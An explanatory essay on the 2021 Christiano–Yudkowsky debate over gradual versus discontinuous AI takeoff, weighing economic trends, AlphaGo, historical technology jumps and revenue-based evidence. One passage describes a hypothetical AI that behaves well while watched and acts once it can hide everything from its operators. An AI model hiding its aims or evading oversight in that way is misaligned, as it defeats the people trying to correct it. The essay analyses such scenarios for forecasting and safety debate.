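# Do smooth AI progress trends favor Christiano's gradualism over Yudkowsky's discontinuity view?

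## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

AI *takeoff* is a hypothesized period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. *Gradualism* is the view that very powerful AI will follow years of slightly weaker AI that already has very large effects. The *discontinuity view* is that AI can pass a threshold and become overwhelmingly powerful without earlier systems having had comparable effects. Paul Christiano defended gradualism and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the discontinuity view in a series of online chats in the autumn of 2021.

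Much of AI progress looks smooth on a graph. Scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) tend to climb year by year, language models' errors fall along regular curves as developers add computing power and data, and revenue from AI products has grown too. This seems to favor Christiano. If AI has come this far in small steps, the last steps will presumably be small as well, and people will live with nearly overwhelming AI for a while before AI becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky rejected that inference. He expected many of the same curves to stay smooth until very near the end, so their smoothness is weak evidence for either view. How much the trends support either view therefore depends on what each man predicted. The two spent several long evenings working that out and never entirely settled it.

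Scott Alexander explained why the answer matters in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a gradual takeoff, people see the change coming. They can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to act, although no single actor has much control over the outcome. In a sudden takeoff, the methods for making AI safe must be ready in advance because there is no chance to learn by trial and error.

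### The essay and the chats

Christiano has a doctorate in learning theory and once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend. He was at the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that AI much smarter than people will probably kill everyone.

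Yudkowsky had debated a version of this question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, invention by invention, as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano (2018) took up the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody usually makes the worse version first. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, and thought that even a slightly worse AGI would radically transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the forum post announcing the essay, he wrote that the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, and that he didn't feel he really understood the other side.

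Yudkowsky responded to the essay on 14 September 2021, at the request of the researcher Richard Ngo. He spent more than four hours pasting passages into a chat channel and typing objections beneath them. Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and the two argued until after midnight. The transcript of that exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), appeared on 22 November. The two talked again on 20 and 21 September, joined by Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and held a last round between October and late November. MIRI (2021) collected these logs with others, including Yudkowsky's exchanges with Ngo and with Rohin Shah, and a written reply from Holden Karnofsky on a related forecasting question. MIRI left the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw", so many of the statements below were typed quickly, late in the evening, during an argument.

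The two also disagreed about the state of AI in 2021. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought people essentially already had the technology for AGI, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He thought they needed to scale it up over the coming decades, and that its effects would grow predictably as they did. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI or could say how far off it was, and that whoever worked it out would probably surprise the world.

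### The four-year-doubling test

Christiano proposed a checkable definition of slow takeoff based on world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

In Christiano's test, "complete" means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that requirement, almost any history would pass, because an economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years containing that year, provided it didn't shrink in the other three.

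If output doubles in *T* years at a steady rate, it grows each year by 2^(1/*T*) − 1. This gives:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

During the September chat, Christiano put current economic growth at 3 to 4% a year, and the highest recent figure he could find was 5.5%, for 2006–2007. For the economy to double in four years, it would have to grow at more than three times that 5.5% rate for all four years. So even the gradualists' "slow" scenario includes an unprecedented economic boom.

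Yudkowsky forecast steady growth of 5% a year, which he recalled as the current rate, until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The essay had described its opponents as expecting growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. He complained that this was not his view either, since in his scenario no human economy ever grows at 3,000%. He was willing to predict the opposite outcome on the test, that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

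Christiano and Yudkowsky flatly disagree on this test. A four-year doubling would clearly show that Christiano was right, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive when the test resolves. They looked for a test that would resolve earlier, and Christiano proposed a year of 10% growth in world output, which is close to the rate that doubles output in eight years. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic and said his model did not rule out 10% growth, but he agreed that such growth, if clearly caused by AI, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

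Although Yudkowsky held the discontinuity view, he expected steadier growth in world output than Christiano did. He thought regulation and institutional inertia would keep the economy growing at its usual rate until an AI could bypass them. Christiano expected growth to accelerate sharply while people were still around. Another decade of smooth 3% growth would therefore not support gradualism unless AI had also stayed weak.

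### Three things "smooth" can mean

The claim that AI progress will be smooth can be about capability, economic impact, or how long the final stage lasts. Separating these makes Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions easier to compare.

The gradualist claim about capability is that each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last at any given task. Yudkowsky did not think this always held; he regarded AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as a clear break from trend. But he conceded that, whatever happens, someone will be able to look back over the development history and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one, and that some step in the process will always turn out to be continuous. He added that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." He denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of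 the effect.

The claim about economic impact is that AI's revenue, the work it does and its contribution to output also grow steadily. Christiano predicted that AI's value would rise gradually across many industries and that investment would rise rapidly. Yudkowsky mostly declined to forecast these quantities. He would not have been greatly surprised if strong AI earned either a lot or very little before the end of the world.

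Gradualists think the final stage, from very powerful AI to AI that nobody can match, will take years, while those who expect a discontinuity think it could take days.

Christiano thought competition and investment would make these three kinds of smoothness occur together, but they don't have to. Capability can climb evenly while impact stays near zero if a system is useless until it reaches some threshold of reliability, or if the law keeps it off the market. Even if both rise evenly for twenty years, the final stage can still take only a week. Most of the available evidence concerns capability (benchmarks, scaling curves) or impact (revenue, investment). There is no comparable data series for the length of the final stage, which is what the two men most wanted to know.

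### Two hours or two years

Much of the September argument about the final stage concerned *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to make the next. The participants used *foom* to mean a very rapid run of this that ends far beyond human ability. Christiano did not deny that something like it would happen. He had written that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would arrive before AI that excelled at it. Yudkowsky replied that there was a hidden assumption in the word "before", because readers would take it to mean five years before when the gap might be five days, or even an hour.

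Cotra brought the two closer to agreement than anyone else did. In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, she doubted that Yudkowsky imagined a much jumpier technology than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours if it fell in the middle of a foom, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. A couple of years was basically what Christiano believed. So she asked how each would spread his probability between two hours and two years. Her reading was that Christiano said "no way" to two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky said "who knows" across the whole range.

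Christiano agreed that his position was "no way", because an AI that can foom in two hours must come after an AI that can foom in two years. Yudkowsky replied that they surely agreed about that, but disagreed about whether the two-year AI clearly comes *more than two years* before the two-hour one. Christiano accepted this description and drily suggested that they could perhaps all agree on a gap of at least two hours.

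The time between the two systems' arrivals determines which one finishes first. If the slower system has a long enough head start, it finishes its two-year foom before anyone builds the faster one, and takeoff lasts years. If the faster system arrives only a month later, it overtakes the slower one. Christiano imagined plotting how long the best AI at each date would need to foom on its own, and guessed that this time halves roughly every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so at that pace the slower system would have a lead of about thirteen years. It would still finish first even if progress sped up severalfold along the way. Yudkowsky did not believe in the graph, and did not think GPT-3 would foom even if someone gave it a billion times longer to think.

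Cotra then framed the disagreement in terms of how long AI would take to foom without human help. That time was in effect infinite for the AI of 2021, and at some point it would become finite. Yudkowsky thought it would drop straight to a fairly small number, while Christiano thought it would drop to a large one and shrink from there. Christiano called this "probably the main important disagreement". It is narrower than the labels "gradual" and "sudden" suggest, and it is hard to check in advance because a quantity that is still infinite gives no trend to extrapolate.

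Christiano was also not certain of gradualism as a whole. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. This is consistent with his saying "no way" to a two-hour takeoff, because a takeoff can fail the four-year-doubling test and still last many months.

### Why "slow" is a poor name

Readers of the 2018 essay quickly objected to its vocabulary. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and a moderate one takes months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale, and some people would call it fast because a few years gives a government little time to prepare. Calendar time is also an imperfect fit for his definition. If an economy doubles in sixteen years, then in eight, four and two, the whole process takes thirty years, but four-fifths of the total increase comes in the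 last six. When Yudkowsky brought up the four-year doubling in the session with Cotra, Christiano said most people would already call it "the end times".

Tom Davidson, a researcher who later modeled takeoff, also considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly continuous but dangerously steep. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes speed from continuity, and both from *timelines*, meaning when advanced AI arrives.

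One of the sharper exchanges over the essay was about timelines. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact *sooner*. He was counting back from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If it arrives in 2040, the late 2030s are already very strange on the gradualist view, but may look fairly ordinary on the discontinuity view. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so counting forward from 2021, their large impacts come later too. He was right that the two views need not share a date for superintelligence. But Christiano's claim about the order of events does not depend on a shared date. Whenever superintelligence comes, gradualism requires that AI's effects on the world were already enormous some years before.

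## Christiano's case: smooth growth is what gradualism predicts

Christiano expects AI to have enormous effects some years before superintelligence, mostly because of the economics of research. He thinks progress jumps in areas where hardly anyone has been working. If a lone programmer maintains the best program for some task, a company that assigns a large team to it can make several years' worth of progress at once, because nobody has tried the obvious ideas. He explained AlphaGo this way.

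Success then attracts money and researchers, who use up the easy gains and leave the harder ones. Each new idea now adds only a little to the combined work of many people, so overall progress is steady even though nobody can predict the individual ideas. A technology that could transform the world is worth a lot of money well before it does so, so Christiano expects its field to be crowded before anyone can use it to win decisively.

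This argument depends on two predictions, as Christiano noted in his first exchange with Yudkowsky. One is that neglected things are easier to improve than things people have already spent heavily on. The other is that people will spend heavily on every technology that matters for AGI. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting on something more like trillions before takeoff. He said that if spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's.

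Christiano allowed for jumps within individual projects. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders the right training trick. Christiano thought this would happen all the time, but not to the best system in the world, whose builders already know the tricks.

### Innovation and industry

In the September session with Cotra, Christiano agreed that he and Yudkowsky differed over "innovation" and "industry". An innovation is a new thing that works, like the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane. An industry is many people improving something that already sells. Christiano thinks innovations start small and become industries as they grow, so by the time a technology matters to the whole economy, it will be improving the way industries do. Airplanes had little effect on travel until people had made them much better. Cotra reads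 him as saying that AI has already had its Wright Flyer moment, which also wasn't immediately a huge deal.

Christiano thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already a "stereotypical industry" in 2021. Early breakthroughs such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had changed people's minds abruptly. Newer ideas increasingly helped about as much as making the model modestly bigger.

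The atomic bomb is the hardest case for Christiano's view, and he called it the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. Even so, he said, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, so the bomb did not come from a neglected effort.

A commenter on the published logs objected that this argument depends on how one defines a "field". When the Wright brothers came along, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small group built AGI with an unexpected technique, a gradualist could say afterwards that few people had been working on that technique, even though many were working on AI. No outcome would then count as evidence against the theory.

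Christiano answered that the same objection applies to solar panels, rockets or any other technology, so if it were serious, abrupt progress would be common. He also made a prediction that could turn out false, saying he would be surprised if an uncrowded technique rapidly overtook the best existing method at a task people care a lot about. New approaches usually begin worse than what they replace. In an important area, people notice and invest well before the new approach catches up, so both approaches improve continuously and there is time to see when one will overtake the other. The commenter was not fully persuaded, since software can go from idea to working product quickly, and a dangerous AI may not need to be a finished product. I think Christiano's reply makes the theory testable, but the prediction then depends on how long the new approach remains visibly worse.

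### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) directly tests Christiano's claim about history. The researchers measured each jump by how many years earlier the advance came than the previous trend implied. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention raises it by 200 units five years after the last record. That is 100 years of progress in 5, or a 95-year discontinuity. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

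The researchers examined 38 trends across 21 case studies and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, which came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. These affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, which does not clearly support gradualism. But the researchers had deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without that selection and still found a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah argued for a much lower number for AI, perhaps 5%, because people have been working on AI for sixty years and a jump right around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump somewhere on the curve.

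The individual cases are more informative than the rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten events, and several fit Christiano's view well. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about 1 mile. It was not very useful as a weapon, and gunmakers were not really competing on altitude. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, whereas explosives had improved by barely a factor of four over the previous thousand years. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

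Other cases fit Christiano's view less well. People clearly wanted to send messages across the Atlantic faster, yet the first telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend. Transatlantic flight fits his view even less well. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range to get across. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, averaged roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners. Steady progress in range and speed had produced a sudden drop in crossing time, and Yudkowsky expects something similar from AI.

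The record in AI itself looks smoother. The researchers found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. They also found none in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, though they had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that this history was relevant. He didn't see how the lengths of bridges could show whether an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning is within reach. Cotra replied, in a later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, that the comparison assumes only that people are trying hard to improve both bridges and AI. The researcher Carl Shulman added that the history includes past computer science. He thought an unprecedented algorithmic leap just as AI began to accelerate its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle". Shulman's view seems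 right as a starting point. Good evidence about how intelligence works should outweigh it, but the two sides disagreed about what that evidence was.

### When AI takes over AI research

Christiano models the crossover from human-driven to AI-driven progress to answer the objection that recursive self-improvement might break the pattern of smooth growth, because AI could become a far better researcher than the people who built it.

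Suppose human researchers double the output of AI systems every year. AI systems can also do some AI research, at first much more slowly than people, but they improve until they could double AI's output in a year on their own. They then take over the research, and the doublings get shorter because each generation is a better researcher than the last. Christiano gave the doubling times as 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, then 6 months, then 3 months. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its capability in 10 seconds, when it would already have overtaken them once it could do so in a year.

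Christiano expects slower fooms to come first for the same reason. Years before any AI could foom in a day, he thinks, another could have done it in a month, and that one would already have foomed.

The crossover model can still produce very fast growth. Doubling times of six months, three months, six weeks and so on add up to one year, so if the halving never stopped, all the remaining doublings would fit into the year after the takeover. Christiano called this version, in which earlier systems have no economic impact, the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him. He thought it "kind of unlikely but at least coherent", and expected that people and AI working together would probably outpace AI working alone.

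Yudkowsky did not accept the starting point. He didn't know how anyone would measure the speed of AI progress, or what the graph's vertical axis would be. He also asked what would happen if human gatekeepers held everything up. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. So his model requires people to start using AI in research about as soon as it becomes useful.

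### The argument from revenue

A year or two after the debate, Christiano used a calculation to press his complaint that Yudkowsky said nothing about near-term trends. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they earn less, but nobody had said how much. Christiano suggested the figure could be anywhere from $10 million, for "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view's figure.

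That range covers six factors of ten. Suppose the fast view spreads its probability evenly over them, so that takeoff is as likely to begin with revenue between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. When revenue reaches *R* and takeoff has not begun, the share of the fast view's probability that remains is

1 − log₁₀(*R* / $10 million) / 6.

The slow view implied that revenue would get that far, so the evidence favors it by a factor of one divided by the probability of that outcome under the fast view.

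| Yearly revenue from general AI | Share of the fast view remaining | Factor in favor of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and thought it was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years. OpenAI's annualized revenue alone passed $10 billion in 2025, as he expected, which puts the factor above 2. Christiano warned that revenue depends on accounting choices, such as which transactions happen inside a single firm, and that cost might be a more reliable measure. Such choices make little difference on a logarithmic scale, where doubling revenue from $10 billion to $20 billion raises the factor only from 2 to 2.2.

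Even the factor of 3 at $100 billion would leave someone who started 95% sure of fast takeoff still 86% sure. Someone who started at even odds would then give slow takeoff 75%. The factor also depends on the range, and Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which lowers the factor at $100 billion to 2.3.

Christiano accepted that this test can only count against fast takeoff, which might seem unfair, and gave an example. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. Every moment the world survives counts against Bob. By the halfway point the evidence favors Alice two to one, because Bob had put half his probability on moments that have now passed. This happens even though Bob made no mistake and the test is fair.

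### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, objected that Christiano was attributing views to him that he doesn't hold. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff, with less than two years between when people widely understand how AGI algorithms work and when explosive change begins. He doesn't think language models are an early form of AGI, so expecting a fast takeoff doesn't commit him to any prediction about how much money they will earn.

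He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to say that the law implicitly spreads its probability from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and sillier to count a measured half-life against it. A physicist would use other knowledge to predict the half-life. Byrnes would likewise forecast language-model revenue by looking at what the systems do and how big their markets are. Translation alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so he thought $1 billion of AI revenue had been easy for anyone to predict. The controversial part of Christiano's view was the $100 trillion, and $1 billion was hardly evidence for or against that.

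Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed implies something about AI's impact before AGI. If systems that aren't AGI transform the world first, then takeoff was slow, whatever happens with AGI later. Anyone who predicts fast takeoff must therefore think the impact of those systems will level off before they transform the world. He asked where it would level off, and why $1 trillion a year should be possible but $10 trillion impossible. The only realistic answer he saw was that AGI would arrive so soon that other AI would have no time to grow.

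I think Christiano is right that fast takeoff limits what earlier AI can do. Conservation of energy, by contrast, places no limit on tritium's half-life. But Byrnes is right that Christiano chose the even spread. Someone who always expected language models to level off at about the impact of the internet, as Byrnes suggested they might, has very little reason to change their mind when revenue reaches $100 billion. Christiano allowed for this too, saying that the whole update might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

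Byrnes expected a plateau because he thought language models were very good at recombining concepts that people already have, but much worse at inventing new ones, learning them permanently and repeatedly building on them without going astray. He expects some future kind of AI to do this in a stable loop, and thinks it could plausibly become radically superhuman within a couple of years of people learning how to build it.

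In 2025 he developed this into a long defense of what he called the "foom & doom" scenario, in which a small group's system quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent. He estimated that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He said he disagrees with them simply because they expect language models to scale that far and he doesn't.

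One researcher who replied gave about a 3% chance to a strong version of the scenario, in which a team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips reaches that point in under two weeks. The researcher also thought the massive investment in AI favored slower takeoff by about two to one, because gradualists had predicted the investment and Yudkowsky had not. But this researcher's gradualism didn't depend heavily on language models. Whatever replaces them should also appear first in a poor version that needs a lot of computing power. If Byrnes is right that the replacement will pass through that stage in a year or two, people watching language model revenue will get almost no warning of it.

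## Yudkowsky's case: the smooth trends are the wrong evidence

Yudkowsky accepts most of the smooth curves, but he objects to inferring from smooth improvement in the technology that its effect on the world will grow smoothly. Better technology has to produce better thinking, which then has to change something outside the computer. A threshold at either step can give a small improvement an enormous effect.

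One of his examples is an AI with a goal that its operators would block. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, they will catch it when it pursues that goal, so its best strategy is to behave well until it can hide everything and then act. A rise of only a few percentage points in its skill at hiding changes its best strategy, and the operators see good behavior until it acts.

Regulation is another example. Yudkowsky expected it to keep economic growth at its usual rate, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when getting permission to sell it takes years.

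### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky had another answer to the claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before the excellent kind. He compared it to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits that each one causes. After *n* generations, a starting quantity has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Over 10,000 generations:

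- 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005
- 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

The two values of *k* differ by 0.2%, but the results differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. Someone who plotted *k* while slowly raising it would see nothing unusual as it passed 1. The same could happen with AI if *k* is the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. Progress would then sustain itself once *k* was above 1, whereas below 1 it would die out unless people kept working on it.

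This shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't show that the effect must be fast. If each generation took a month, a factor of 1.001 would mean growth of about 1.2% a year. The speed depends on how long a generation takes and how far the factor rises above 1.

A reader of the published logs suggested a simple model in which AI quality *A* improves at the rate

*h* + *rA*,

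where *h* is the contribution of human researchers and *r* measures how effectively AI improves itself. At first *A* grows in a nearly straight line, and later it grows exponentially. The reader compared the change to water reaching its boiling point. But when AI's contribution catches up with the human one, *rA* equals *h*, so total progress is only twice as fast as it was under people alone. Christiano replied that this agreed with his own crossover model.

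This model produces Yudkowsky's outcome only if *r* itself jumps. Another reader compared Yudkowsky's picture of AGI to a steam locomotive with a missing part, which moves only as fast as people can push it until someone fits the part, and then accelerates to full speed. Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can work this way is that it seems to have done so once before.

### Humans and chimpanzees

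Evolution shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. The same brains can also do nuclear physics, which our ancestors never needed. Yudkowsky concludes that there is a *core of generality*, a compact set of cognitive abilities that, once found, works across very many domains. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world.

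Christiano's reply, already in his 2018 essay, was that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Traits under selection change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so if generality is useful, they will build it in as early as they can, in a weak and expensive form, and then improve it.

Yudkowsky thought the example still showed what designs are possible. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so whatever evolution was selecting for, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce ability in a great many fields at once. AI developers might find such a change before weaker AI has spread through the economy. He granted that training neural networks, which absorb huge numbers of shallow patterns, may produce smoother progress, but he did not accept that smoother progress is the default.

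The two then argued about how small the change had been. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, or in further changes of the kind already under way in primates. Yudkowsky pointed out that elephants have brains three or four times heavier than ours. If size were enough, he said, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a big brain is a relatively small burden on a big body. Christiano answered that brain size had been accelerating in both primates and birds, so any threshold lay well before chimpanzees and humans separated. When Cotra pressed him, Yudkowsky said his view didn't strictly require a major algorithmic change after that separation.

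That concession weakens the analogy. The more the difference comes from size, the more it resembles making a neural network bigger, which developers do in steps they can measure. Yudkowsky said that intelligence would be less frightening if our ancestors had got predictable returns from more of the same. But the human example still shows a long delay before the impact. Someone judging by visible effects 20,000 years ago would have seen an animal with some handaxes. Christiano thought the growth of brains and culture had made the direction obvious by then, but Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano could have predicted it.

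### Which curves he discounts

Yudkowsky considers world output one of the smoothest measures there is, and therefore one of the least informative. It adds up a vast number of small things, and production has many stages, so bottlenecks at other stages limit the effect of a huge improvement at one. He would expect output to change smoothly whether or not AI was about to become overwhelming.

He also distrusts trend lines drawn afterwards. If his forecast came true and anybody survived, he said, someone would fit a curve to the data, including the last three years, and say everything had gone according to trend. Christiano's answer was to make the forecasts beforehand. He thinks that historically, extending trends has worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting.

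Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample was the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1988 book, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the computing curve but wrong about everything he derived from it, because the curve left out algorithms. No humanlike AI appeared in 2010. In his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky invents a dialogue in which a skeptic remarks that people predicted nuclear weapons and airplanes, but didn't predict that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Moravec then presents his "surprisingly regular" graph.

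The example is weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound. Christiano and Cotra read Moravec's book as forecasting human-level AI when the hardware became cheap, in about 2030. Yudkowsky found a source that also gave Moravec's forecast as "40 years" from 1988. Christiano remarked that if Yudkowsky's own expectations were right, Moravec would be one of the most accurate forecasters of his day. Christiano agreed, though, that Moravec's reason for waiting for the cheap computer didn't make much sense.

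A reader sympathetic to Yudkowsky offered a better example from economics. In the 1960s economists relied on a curve fitted to past inflation and unemployment. Milton Friedman looked at what produced the relationship and forecast that it would break down in the next recession, as it did in the 1970s. Another reader answered that gradualists expect straight lines only for measures that people are working hard to improve, and only if that effort also keeps growing steadily. Friedman also said roughly when the curve would fail, while Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know when AI trends will break.

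### Secrets off the main road

Christiano's view depends on investors finding the path to AGI early. Yudkowsky compared this to a world without "Thielian secrets", named after the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that there are important truths people could discover but mostly haven't. In Christiano's world, nobody can spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky said that Earth isn't that efficient, unlike a fictional world he had written about, where vaccine factories stand ready before a pandemic starts.

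Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might be "a weird prototype off to one side" of the main investment. There was plenty of money in transport when the Wright brothers built their airplane, and billions were going into software when a small DeepMind team built AlphaGo. So a trillion dollars of AI research would not settle whether progress will be gradual if the dangerous system came from a project that had received little of that money.

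Investors can react late even when they have strong incentives to look ahead. When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in September 2021, markets were falling over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which Yudkowsky had been reading about for weeks. He asked why investment would smooth out the arrival of AGI if traders couldn't smooth out the reaction to Evergrande. Christiano noted drily that the market had fallen 1.5% in two trading days.

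Bensinger and Shah identified a clearer point of disagreement. Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day make bombs able to destroy cities. The power of the first such bomb would depend on the physics, and a list of earlier inventions would hardly help predict it. Shah said he would start from how often technologies have sudden, large effects, perhaps one time in twenty, and revise that estimate if AGI worked on a principle as new as nuclear fission. He saw no sign that it did. Bensinger thought no new principle was necessary, because human intelligence had already taken over the world.

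Yudkowsky thought it possible that AGI would come from the approach everyone was already taking, without any secret, though he found this somewhat less likely. He thought everybody would die in that case too.

### How big a jump was AlphaGo?

Both men cited AlphaGo, but they disagreed largely about how to measure it. Christiano first measured it in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier, with about one of those stones coming from extra computing power. This gain was close to the trend. The later system, which learned entirely by playing against itself, gained about eight more stones, and Christiano estimated that it was about six years ahead of schedule.

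Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the jump look small. He said the obvious measure was *Elo*, a scale that rates players' strength from their results against each other. A player rated 200 points higher than another should score about 76% against them.

Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the later system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

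3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, in about 5 years.

This puts it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and a little more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. He first estimated a lead of seven to nine years, then settled on about ten. That would barely qualify as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, and would be far from a large one.

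Yudkowsky was right that the jump in Go was bigger than Christiano had first said. Christiano's explanation still holds, though, because few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind did. The jump supports Yudkowsky's view only if AGI research is similarly neglected, which was already in dispute.

Yudkowsky also cared about how surprised people had been. He recalled expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol. Readers checked and found that the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus had both given it about 65% the day before the match. The surprise seems to have come earlier, in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. Bostrom had written in 2014 that, at the current rate of progress, programs might need another decade to beat the world champion.

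### What he would and would not rule out

Yudkowsky made few forecasts about the years before AGI, but he did say how he would react to various developments:

| Development | Yudkowsky's reaction in September 2021 |
|---|---|
| A benchmark with two years of steady data stays on trend | Wouldn't necessarily predict a break |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding model, stagnates for five years | No right to be very surprised |
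| Codex leaps ahead in two years and programmers adopt it everywhere | No right to be very surprised |
| AI passes from first competence to beyond the best humans in ever shorter times | Weakly predicted |
| Language models need a large architectural change before they really seem to understand | Predicted |
| A single AGI project spends more than $50 billion | Weak evidence for Christiano |
| Spending reaches $10 trillion | Christiano's view predicts this perhaps 20 times more strongly |
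| The technology that leads to AGI already earns and attracts trillions | "Pretty darn prohibited" |

The prediction of ever shorter times came from comparing Go with chess, where programs had taken longer to get from competent to unbeatable. It was hard to turn into a bet because Christiano also expected AI to cross the human range in years rather than decades.

Christiano said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if he saw AI that looked very capable but added little economic value, a large break in the relationship between a model's size and its performance, or a single new idea that helped as much as making the model ten times bigger.

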